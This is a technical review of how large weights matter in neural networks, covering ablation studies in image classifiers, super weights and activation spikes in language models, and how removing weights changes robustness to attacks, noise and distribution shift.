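Chen and colleagues examined the large weights more closely in LeNet, a small image classifier, and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They ranked the weights across each network and divided them into tenths. In three separate tests, they compared the ranking with the effect of removing single weights, changed whole tenths without removing them, and retrained the network after removing a tenth.

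In the single-weight test, the top tenths overlapped by about a quarter on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the overlap declined over most of the later tenths. Looking only at the top 1% to 2% of weights didn't clearly improve the result on CIFAR-10, but it did on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. The overlap in the top tenth was higher, at 42%, for a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices.

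The overlap may be low partly because accuracy is a crude measure of a weight's importance. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but accuracy on a 6,000-image test set can take only 6,001 values, so huge numbers of weights must tie. Breaking ties arbitrarily pulls the overlap towards the 10% that unrelated rankings would give. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, and consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet. Ranking weights by the change in loss would produce far fewer ties.

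The second test is the one that compares adding to weights with scaling them. The table gives the range of results over both ResNets and both datasets:

| Change | Largest tenth | Second tenth | Random tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or subtracting | 15.7–45.2 | 5.8–18.9 | 2.4–10.7 |
| Multiplying or dividing | 55.6–79.3 | 3.8–6.4 | 2.5–5.1 |

Chen and colleagues mislabel these numbers as percentage points of accuracy lost. Judging by their colour scales, the ResNets reach at most about 40% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, so accuracy there could not have fallen by 72 points. In 15 of the 16 rows of results, the entries for the ten tenths and the random control also add up to 100, apart from rounding, so they look like shares of the total damage in each row. The apparent drops of 79 and 45 points in ResNet-18 would then be shares too, and the real drops in accuracy remain unknown.

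Comparisons within a row should still hold if the entries are shares. When weights were changed by addition or subtraction, changing the largest tenth did 3 to 9 times as much damage as changing a random tenth. With multiplication or division, it did 12 to 29 times as much. The addition and subtraction results are better evidence that large weights are more sensitive, but they don't rule out an effect of location.

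The row for subtraction in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet also looks wrong. Three consecutive tenths of smaller weights have exactly the same value, 21.37, which is higher than the 15.69 for the largest tenth. This may be a copying error, or all three changes may have reduced the network's performance to the same minimum.

### Retraining after the largest weights are gone

The third test is whether the other weights can take over. Chen and colleagues zeroed one tenth of the weights, froze them at zero, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. Without the largest tenth, according to their results section, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance for ten classes, and stayed there. They recovered from losing any other tenth. LeNet lost a lot of accuracy but stayed above chance. On the futures charts, its accuracy after retraining was 50.0% without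 the largest tenth and between 54.6% and 55.0% when any other tenth was removed instead.

The abstract describes a milder outcome, with accuracy 10% to 20% below the baseline. That might be true of LeNet, but not of the ResNets that fell from roughly 80% to 10%. According to the results section, removing the largest tenth leaves performance at the level of the random-removal control. Taken literally, that would mean the largest weights are no harder to replace than random ones. The study has no variance estimates or significance tests, so it's hard to know how far to trust any of these figures.

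Splitting the largest tenth of weights into narrower bands showed that the lasting damage came from losing around the top 0.1%, or roughly 11,000 weights in ResNet-18. Both ResNets recovered almost fully from losing the other bands.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to recover partly because it lost capacity, since the frozen weights can no longer learn. But each tenth contains the same number of weights, so that number alone can't explain why only the largest tenth was irreplaceable. Capacity could matter if the removed weights made up most of one small layer. If they made up all of it, retraining couldn't repair the layer because its connections would stay at zero.

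Another possibility is that the ranking included the scales in the batch normalisation layers. The paper excludes biases from the ranking but doesn't discuss these scales. They start at 1 in a standard ResNet, far above most connection weights, so they would rank near the top. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, or 0.04% of its parameters, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, or 0.11%.

Freezing those scales at zero would permanently shut off the channels, and accuracy would fall to chance. The standard LeNet has no such layers, which would explain why it did better. The scales would also explain why multiplying and dividing had such a concentrated effect on the largest tenth, since adding a small constant hardly changes a scale near 1. This is a conjecture, but listing the parameters in the damaging band would settle it.

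### From one weight to an activation spike

The most extreme results come from the super weights in some language models. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing just one of Llama-7B's nearly 7 billion weights stops it from producing meaningful text.

The model represents each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, as a vector of several thousand numbers. Each position in the vector is called a channel. Each layer in turn adds to this vector, first through an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP, called the down projection, which converts the block's wide internal vector back to the normal width.

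If X is the internal vector and W the down-projection matrix, channel j of the output is

Y_j = Σ_k W_jk X_k

Usually many terms contribute to Y_j. But if one input X_k is enormous and the weight W_jk that multiplies it is also unusually large, their product is much larger than the other terms combined, so Y_j ≈ W_jk X_k. In the third layer of Llama-7B, the weight in row 3,968 that multiplies input 7,003 produces a huge value in channel 3,968 this way. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation, and other researchers call such values massive activations.

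Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain where the enormous input comes from. The MLP first makes two projections of the token's vector and multiplies them together entry by entry. In the blocks that create the spikes, the relevant rows of the two projection matrices are nearly parallel, so the multiplication is close to squaring a single number. For a spike channel k, the output is roughly

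λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised vector entering the block, s is a particular direction and λ is a very large constant. Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no component in that direction, so nothing unusual happens to them.

The first token in a text is the main exception. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map steers it towards s. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when they come first. Full stops and newlines can also trigger one.

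After that, the spike persists because later blocks add to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Most of them add values to the spike channels that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks add a value of similar size and opposite sign, which cancels the spike.

In between, the spike changes what the later blocks receive. Each block first normalises the vector by dividing it by its length and multiplying by the square root of the number of channels. If a vector has 4,096 channels, with a spike of 1,000 in one and values of about 1 in the others, its length is about 1,002, so normalisation turns the spike into about 64 and the other values into about 0.06. The later blocks therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the original token was.

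Many attention heads use that near-constant vector as a default target, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) tested whether the spike causes the sinks in Llama 3 8B by removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The spike didn't form, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

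In the model's middle layers, the first token's vector is normally so much longer than the others that it accounts for almost all of the total squared length, which makes the set of vectors nearly one-dimensional. The same intervention removed the spike and prevented this compression. The experiment removed an MLP's entire output for one token, so it links the spike to its later effects but doesn't isolate the role of one weight.

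### How to find a super weight, and what its removal does

Yu and colleagues base their detection method on the formula for Y_j. They run one prompt through the model and record the largest activation entering and leaving each down projection. The position of a spike in the input gives the super weight's column, and the position of a spike in the output gives its row. They then zero that weight and repeat the search until the largest spikes are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the highest number, six. In the chat and instruction-tuned versions they checked, the super weights were in the same places as in the original models.

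They ran four versions of Llama-7B on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tasks and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2:

| Version of Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, spike restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The third row is the more important comparison for weight magnitude. Some of those 7,000 weights are larger than the super weight, yet removing all of them lowered accuracy by less than one point. So the super weight's size doesn't explain why the model depends on it. It differs from the other weights in the enormous input it multiplies, as Wanda's score would suggest, and in how later layers use the result.

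For the last row, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the original spike at the layer where it first appears. If the weight worked only by producing the spike, this should repair the model. It recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, but two of the seven scores, 56.93 and 70.01, match the intact model's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error. Without those two tasks, the recovery is 31%.

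Restoring the spike helped perplexity even less. It undid only about a tenth of the increase in the model's average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. So most of the damage to text prediction came from something other than the missing spike. The super weight also writes to the same channel for every other token, and the experiment didn't restore those smaller contributions.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards very common words and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, "the" became roughly twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The collapse shows that Llama-7B depends on this weight, but not that the weight is specific to any one ability.

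Nor do language models in general need the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. Here are the results for four normalisation schemes:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, before each block | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
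| The same, but with attention inputs normalised only in the queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each channel separately | 153 | 10.0 |

The last three designs mostly avoided the spikes and predicted text at least as well. They still had attention sinks, so the sinks must have formed in another way. The spike in a standard model seems to be one of several possible solutions, and one that later layers come to depend on during training. It would be interesting to search the other models for super weights, because a model without large spikes might also spread this function over many weights.

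### The replication, and what it doesn't separate

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed a few weights in each of ten models. In the first five below, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located from activation spikes, and in the other five, the two largest weights they found in the down projections.

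| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
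| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 largest | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 largest | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The choice of measure affects how severe the damage from ablation looks. Ablation raised OLMo-7B's perplexity more than 4,000-fold, but the model still answered 60.5% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions where chance is about 25%. This is because picking the least unlikely of four fixed answers is much easier than writing text.

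The results confirm that a network can depend on a handful of weights, and that some networks can do without their very largest ones. They don't show that the last five models lack super weights, because the method of choosing the weights changed along with the models, and either change could explain the different results. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that the damage from pruning super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

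Some evidence casts doubt on the selection method. Llama 3.1 8B is closely related to Llama 3 8B, which collapsed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found massive activations in Qwen2.5 models larger than the one in the replication. The comparison with 7,000 other weights in Llama-7B had already shown that magnitude is a poor way to find a super weight in that model.

The paper is also inconsistent about how it chose the weights in the OLMo models. Its methods section refers to magnitude, while its appendix and limitations list refer to the locations from Yu and colleagues. This matters because if the largest weights in OLMo-1B were also its super weights, magnitude would be a good guide in some models but useless in others.

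A direct test would apply both selection rules to every model, removing the same number of weights each time:

| Models | Weights located by activation spikes | Largest other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B | Collapse | To be tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Gemma 2 9B | To be tested | No effect |
| Llama-7B, from Yu and colleagues | Collapse | Little effect, even with 7,000 removed |

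If the spike method found weights in the second group whose removal caused a collapse, the selection rule would explain the earlier null results. If it found candidates there but removing them did nothing, the models really would differ. The test needs to use the trained weights without rescaling them, because rescaling can change which ones rank as largest.

Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 passages of text and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes in each. Nine weights did so in every passage, which suggests that the spikes are a stable feature of the model rather than a quirk of one prompt. But Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B. A weight that consistently produces a spike may therefore not be critical, so each candidate still needs an ablation.

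Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, freezing everything else, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training the largest 4,096 gave 26.3%, but training 4,096 random weights in the down projections, excluding the super weights, raised accuracy to 64.2%.

This is evidence that OLMo-1B is unusually sensitive to changes in some of its large weights, although the random control used a single seed. It's less clear that super weights are responsible. The paper uses "super weights" for all the weights in these training runs, which number in the thousands in some cases and changed by about 8% on average. In the models where Yu and colleagues tried enlarging the true super weights, a suitable increase slightly improved accuracy. So an 8% change in two weights seems unlikely to cause a collapse on its own, and the damage may come from changing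 many large weights together.

### Large weights that only harm predictions

A large weight can also make a network's predictions worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to any possible next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

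The connection, though, is a virtual weight rather than a stored parameter. A virtual weight is the product of the stored weights along a path through the model. On the direct path, the virtual weight between the current token and a possible next token is the dot product of the vector the model looks up for the current token and the output vector for the next one.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries. "IN" has the input vector (3, 1), "E" has the output vector (1, 1), and "utions" has the output vector (2, 0). The virtual weights are then

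- from "IN" to "E": 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4
- from "IN" to "utions": 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6

The second is larger, perhaps because the network needs that output vector to predict "utions" correctly after other tokens. We can't remove it by zeroing a stored number without side effects. Setting the 3 to zero removes the connection to "utions" but also reduces the connection to "E" from 4 to 1. Ablating a virtual weight means subtracting its contribution during the calculation, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing a particular parameter.

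The real model has the same problem on a larger scale. Its vectors have 256 entries and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Including those that pass through attention and the MLP, it has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times as many as the weights it stores, so training can't adjust them independently. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that result from this sharing and are useless or harmful.

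To identify them, they measure two things. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when they remove it, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far removing it would move the model's predictions in any direction, good or bad. For a virtual weight that adds an amount a to the score of one token, and a token probability p, the estimate for one position in a text is

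½ a² p(1 − p)

Because effectiveness depends on p, a large weight can have almost no effect. In the example, the virtual weight of 6 to "utions" has an effectiveness of about 0.00002 if "utions" has a probability of one in a million, while the weight of 4 to "E" has an effectiveness of 1.28 if "E" has a probability of 0.2. In the real model, other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that its connection from "IN" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective ones from that token. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and plausible continuations in capital letters up.

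Size is sometimes a reliable guide. For example, one of the model's internal features responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights correctly favour the full stop and the pieces of characters that often come next. Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

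They then removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest virtual weights first did much more damage at every removal fraction. But many weights still remained. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights were helpful on average, if only slightly, so this tiny model does not reduce to a short list of important connections, whether large or small.

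## Why removing large weights can raise or lower robustness to altered inputs

In this section, robustness means input robustness. Removing a large weight can ruin a network's performance on ordinary inputs or barely affect it. The effect on altered inputs is harder to predict, because a connection that carries useful information also carries whatever an attacker adds to the input. In a linear classifier, we can work out exactly when removal helps, and much of the reasoning also applies to deep networks.

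### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of two features, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts class +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an input with correct class y is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The strength μ_i of feature i is the average of y·x_i, or how far the feature points towards the correct class on average. The average margin is then Σ w_i μ_i.

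Now let an attacker shift every feature by up to ε. The worst attack pushes each feature against its weight, which lowers the margin by |w_i|ε per feature, or ε‖w‖₁ in the notation that Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. If the weights are positive, the average margin under attack is

Σ w_i μ_i − Σ w_i ε = Σ w_i (μ_i − ε)

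Removing weight i changes this by w_i(ε − μ_i), so the attacked margin rises exactly when μ_i is below ε. The size of the weight sets how large the change is, and the strength of the feature sets its direction. (A negative weight on a feature with positive strength points the wrong way on average, so removing it raises both margins.)

Take w = (3, 1) and ε = 0.3, and put the large weight on either a weak or a strong feature:

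| Average margin | Large weight on the weak feature, μ = (0.2, 1.0) | Large weight on the strong feature, μ = (1.0, 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, all weights present | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 | 3.0 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| Attacked, all weights present | 1.6 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.4 | 3.2 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Clean, large weight removed | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Attacked, large weight removed | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |

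In both columns, an attack subtracts 0.9 through the large weight. That weight adds only 0.6 when the feature is weak but 3.0 when it is strong. The weights are the same in both columns, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

Training can put a large weight on a weak feature if the feature is reliable. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) uses a Gaussian model in which each feature has its own independent noise. Without an attacker, the best weight for a feature in this model is its mean, which measures its strength, divided by its variance. A feature with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1/15 gets a weight of 3, while a feature with a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. Low variance gives no protection against an attacker's shift, because the shift is not random noise.

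The best linear classifier for attacked inputs leaves such features out. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) show in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that, for two Gaussian classes, this classifier soft-thresholds the mean, which amounts to subtracting ε from each strength and using zero if the result would be negative. With equal noise in every feature, strengths of (0.2, 1.0) give weights of (0, 0.7), and strengths of (1.0, 0.2) give weights of (0.7, 0). If the noise is independent but unequal, the nonzero weights change size, but the same weights are zero.

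Galloway and colleagues trained a classifier on real images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using only weights of +1 and −1. The pixels near the border carry almost no information about the digit, but their weights were as large as any others. Galloway and colleagues suggest that pruning these weights would make the classifier more robust, as the formula predicts, but they didn't test this.

### Why average margin is not accuracy

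Accuracy is the fraction of inputs with positive margins, so a higher average margin can go with lower accuracy. For example, three attacked inputs with margins of −0.1, −0.1 and 2 have an average margin of 0.6, but only one is classified correctly. If all three margins were 0.1, the average would be lower and all three inputs would be classified correctly. Doubling every weight also doubles every margin without changing any predictions.

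With Gaussian noise, accuracy depends on the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margin. Suppose the variances are 1/15 and 1 when the large weight is on the weak feature, and 1/3 and 1/5 when it is on the strong one, so that w = (3, 1) is the best clean classifier in both cases. Removing the large weight then has these effects:

| | Large weight on the weak feature | Large weight on the strong feature |
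| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 90% → 84% | 96% → 67% |
| Robust accuracy | 62% → 76% | 87% → 41% |
| Conditional robust accuracy | 70% → 90% | 90% → 61% |

Here robust accuracy and conditional robust accuracy move in the same direction as the attacked margin, while clean accuracy falls in both cases. If the features have independent noise and the attacked margin is positive at first, removing a feature weaker than ε always raises robust accuracy, because it raises the attacked margin and reduces the spread of the margins. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) uses a similar step in a proof. In its model, the shift against a feature is 2ε and the feature's mean is η. When 2ε is at least η, setting a positive weight to zero can only lower the risk.

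Removal can help even when the feature is somewhat stronger than ε. When the large weight is on the weak feature, removing that weight raises robust accuracy once ε exceeds about 0.12, but raises the attacked margin only once ε exceeds 0.2. Between those values, accuracy gains more from losing the feature's noise than it loses from the smaller margin.

The opposite can happen if the noise in the two features is linked. Keep w = (3, 1), μ = (0.2, 1.0) and ε = 0.3, but let the features be

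x₁ = 0.2y − z/3 and x₂ = y + z

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise cancels in the total, since 3x₁ + x₂ = 1.6y. Every margin is 1.6 on clean inputs and 0.4 under attack, so robust accuracy is 100%. Removing the large weight raises the average attacked margin to 0.7, just as before. But nothing now cancels z, and robust accuracy falls to 76%. The rule about μ_i and ε is still right about the average margin, but it gives the wrong direction for accuracy. Since neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, this is not a remote possibility.

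Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a linear classifier's robust accuracy can be no higher than its clean accuracy times the average margin of the correctly classified inputs, divided by ε‖w‖₁. With the large weight on the weak feature, that limit is at least 1.6/1.2, or 133%, so it doesn't restrict robust accuracy. A large average margin allows high robust accuracy but doesn't ensure it.

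The effect also depends on the kind of attack. An attacker who can change only a few features, but by a large amount, would naturally target those with the largest weights. Galloway and colleagues took classifiers trained to resist small changes to every pixel and reduced their accuracy to chance by setting a few pixels, those with the most positive and most negative weights, to their maximum value. Removing large weights weakens this kind of attack more than one that changes every feature slightly, but it helps only if the features behind those weights didn't contribute more to correct classification than to the attack.

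### Deep networks: margin divided by sensitivity

In a deep network, the margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The gradient ∇m(x) lists how fast the margin changes with each input value. For small attacks,

attacked margin ≈ m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁

Suppose removing some weights lowers the margin by Δm and the gradient norm ‖∇m‖₁ by ΔG. The attacked margin rises when Δm is less than ε·ΔG. In the linear classifier, Δm is w_i μ_i on average and ΔG is w_i, so the condition is again μ_i < ε. An experimenter can measure Δm and ΔG in a deep network without knowing what its features are. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, because larger input changes switch ReLU units on or off, which changes the gradient.

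For larger changes, we need a limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere nearby. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit. Changing the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin is 2 and L is 4, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the prediction. Guo and colleagues use the general form of this guarantee, which divides the lead over each rival class by the corresponding Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result.

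Robustness therefore depends on the margin divided by the sensitivity. Removing weights raises this ratio only if the margin falls by a smaller percentage than the sensitivity does. If an attacker can move the input only a limited Euclidean distance, the sensitivity of a linear classifier is ‖w‖₂, the length of its weight vector. Removing the large weight from (3, 1) cuts this length by 68%, from 3.16 to 1. If the large weight was on the weak feature, the average margin falls by 38%, so the average distance from the decision boundary (counted as negative for wrong answers) rises from 0.51 to 1. If it was on the strong feature, the average margin falls by 94%, and the average distance falls from 1.01 to 0.2.

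Lowering a network's sensitivity alone may not improve its robustness. Halving all the weights in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides both its scores and its Lipschitz constant by eight, but its predictions and the input changes needed to flip them stay the same. For this reason, Galloway and colleagues object to treating a low Lipschitz constant as robustness in itself.

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) found that adversarially trained image classifiers with smaller weights were more robust, up to the point where the penalty on weight size kept them from fitting the data. We shouldn't expect the same benefit from deleting large weights from a finished network, because those classifiers adapted to having small weights as they trained. Image classifiers of this kind also normally use batch normalisation, which cancels out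 the overall scale of many weights, so the size of those weights is partly arbitrary.

### Removing a weight can make a network more sensitive

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so researchers usually work with upper bounds. One common bound uses the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound for the whole network. For example, three layers with spectral norms of at most 2 can magnify a change by a factor of at most 8.

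Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use a looser bound for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards. They replace each matrix's largest stretch with the smaller of two numbers:

- the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the square root of its largest column sum times its largest row sum, both taken over magnitudes

Setting an entry to zero can't increase either number, so pruning provably never raises the upper bound on the reward an agent can lose to an attacker.

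The paper's title claims more than this, because lowering an upper bound on the loss doesn't always lower the loss. If the bound falls from 100 to 50, the loss could still rise from 10 to 30. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that pruning doesn't always lower a sharper bound based on the network's local gradients. In their experiments, which combined pruning with training, robustness on one simulated walking task collapsed after they had removed about half the weights.

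A small matrix shows how the bound and the real sensitivity can move in opposite directions. Consider what happens when we set the −1 in [[1, 1], [1, −1]] to zero:

| | [[1, 1], [1, −1]] | [[1, 1], [1, 0]] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest stretch | 1.414 | 1.618 |
| Pedley and colleagues' bound | 2 | 1.732 |

For the input (0.85, 0.53), the original matrix gives about (1.38, 0.32), because the −1 makes the two inputs partly cancel in the second output. Removing the −1 prevents this cancellation and gives a longer output, (1.38, 0.85).

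All the entries have the same magnitude here, but the result doesn't depend on that. If we change the −1 to −1.1, it becomes the largest weight in magnitude, and the matrix's largest stretch is 1.5. Removing it still raises the largest stretch to 1.618. Removing the entry makes the matrix less sensitive only if the entry is below about −1.24.

The effect can be much larger in a big matrix. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) describes a random matrix with positive and negative entries in which deleting the negative ones, about half the total, raises the largest stretch from a constant to an amount that grows with the square root of the matrix's width. For example, a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns and entries uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01 should have a largest stretch of about 1.15. After the deletion,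 the entries average 0.0025, so giving every input the same value produces outputs about 25 times that value.

Removing the largest weights would rarely have such an extreme effect, because it usually removes both positive and negative weights. In some random matrices, it can even reduce the largest stretch. According to *Norms of random matrices* (2016), when that stretch is too big, zeroing a few of the largest entries can bring it down, under certain assumptions about how the entries are distributed. Removing whole neurons is also safer, because zeroing entire rows or columns never increases the largest stretch, a fact used in *Optimal and algorithmic norm regularization of random matrices* (2020). The margin can still fall even when the largest stretch does not increase.

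Removing a large weight can also raise sensitivity by activating a nonlinear unit. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ − 3x₂). On the input (1, 1) it outputs 0, and small changes in the input have no effect. If we remove the −3, the unit outputs x₁ at this input, so any small change in x₁ changes the output. The unit is now more sensitive at (1, 1), even though every bound based on the sizes of the weights has gone down.

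Guo and colleagues' theorem for deep networks has a similar limitation. It shows that an upper bound on the average Lipschitz constant falls as more weights are removed at random, and they infer that moderate sparsity should make a network more robust. That hypothesis is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover the margin or the effect of removing the largest weights first.

### Random noise

Random noise affects a linear classifier less than an attack of similar size, because the errors in different features partly cancel. If each feature receives independent noise with standard deviation τ, the average margin stays the same, but its variance grows by

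τ² Σ w_i²

Random noise in the inputs adds variance to the output in proportion to the square of each weight, so a weight of 3 adds nine times as much variance as a weight of 1. Under an attack that changes every feature by the same amount, the weight of 3 shifts the output only three times as much.

In the example with the large weight on the weak feature, removing that weight improves accuracy on noisy inputs only when τ is above about 0.36. At τ = 0.3, removal lowers accuracy slightly, from 84% to 83%, although it clearly helped against an attack with ε = 0.3. At τ = 1, it raises accuracy from 68% to 76%. If the large weight is on the strong feature, removing it at τ = 1 lowers accuracy from 81% to 57%.

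A few very large weights can matter more under noise than under attack. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 weights of 0.01 and a single weight of 1. The large weight accounts for about 1% of ‖w‖₁ but half of the sum of squares. Removing it barely reduces the harm from an attacker who can shift every feature, but it halves the variance that noise adds. Whether accuracy improves depends on how much the large weight contributed to the margin.

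In a deep network, the gradient replaces w if the noise is small. This reasoning applies to independent noise in each pixel. Fog and blur change many pixels together and may move a feature in the same direction in every image, which makes them more like a change in the feature's strength.

### Features that stop predicting the label

Under distribution shift, the strengths of features change. Suppose most cows in a training set stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. The background is then a strong feature, and a classifier may give it a large weight. In new photographs, the background may be unrelated to the animal, or cows may mostly appear on beaches.

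If feature i has strength μ′_i in the new data, its weight contributes w_i μ′_i to the average margin. Removing a positive weight raises that margin exactly when μ′_i is negative. If μ′_i is zero, the average margin doesn't change, but removing the weight can still improve accuracy by taking out variation that no longer carries information.

Take the large weight on the strong feature, with w = (3, 1) and μ = (1.0, 0.2). These are the effects of removing it for three possible strengths of that feature in the new data, with the noise unchanged:

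| New strength of the feature | Average margin | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, as in training | 3.2 → 0.2 | 96% → 67% |
| 0, no longer related to the label | 0.2 → 0.2 | 54% → 67% |
| −0.5, now points to the wrong class | −1.3 → 0.2 | 23% → 67% |

Removing this weight makes the classifier much less robust to attacks, but more robust if the feature stops predicting the label. For example, the background in a photograph of a cow is hard to change with tiny alterations to pixels, but easy to change by photographing the cow somewhere else.

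### Predictions that an experiment could refute

This account makes several predictions about removing a set of large weights from a trained network without retraining:

- If removal lowers the clean margin, it should also lower the attacked margin at very small attack budgets. Any benefit should appear only above a budget of about Δm/ΔG. In the linear example with the large weight on the weak feature, that budget is 0.2. If a large benefit appeared at much smaller budgets, either the account would be wrong or the attack would have failed.
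- Among sets of weights with matched sizes, removing those with a low Δm/ΔG should help more than removing those with a high one. If the ratio made no difference but magnitude did, size would be setting the direction of the effect after all.
- Adversarial training at a budget of ε should already have reduced the weights on features weaker than ε. Removing the largest weights should therefore help ordinary networks more often than adversarially trained ones tested at the same budget. The opposite result would suggest that the linear model is a poor guide to what adversarial training does.
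- If an experimenter plants a cue in the training images, such as a border whose colour matches the label, removing the weights that respond to it should lower accuracy while the cue holds and raise it when the cue is reversed. If accuracy fell in both cases, those weights must also have been doing other useful work.

Testing the first two predictions requires measuring margins and gradients before and after the ablation, because robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the margin shrank or the sensitivity changed.

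## What experiments show about weight removal and robustness to altered inputs

Experiments have variously found that removing weights makes networks more robust to altered inputs, makes them less robust, or has no effect on robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel describe this conflict in earlier work. *Adversarial robustness of pruned neural networks* found that removing many of the smallest weights preserved accuracy on ordinary images but substantially reduced it under attack. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the effect of pruning on adversarial robustness*, removed larger structures from ordinarily trained networks and reported that robustness improved by an amount that could compete with adversarial training. Guo and colleagues also found that sparser networks were more robust.

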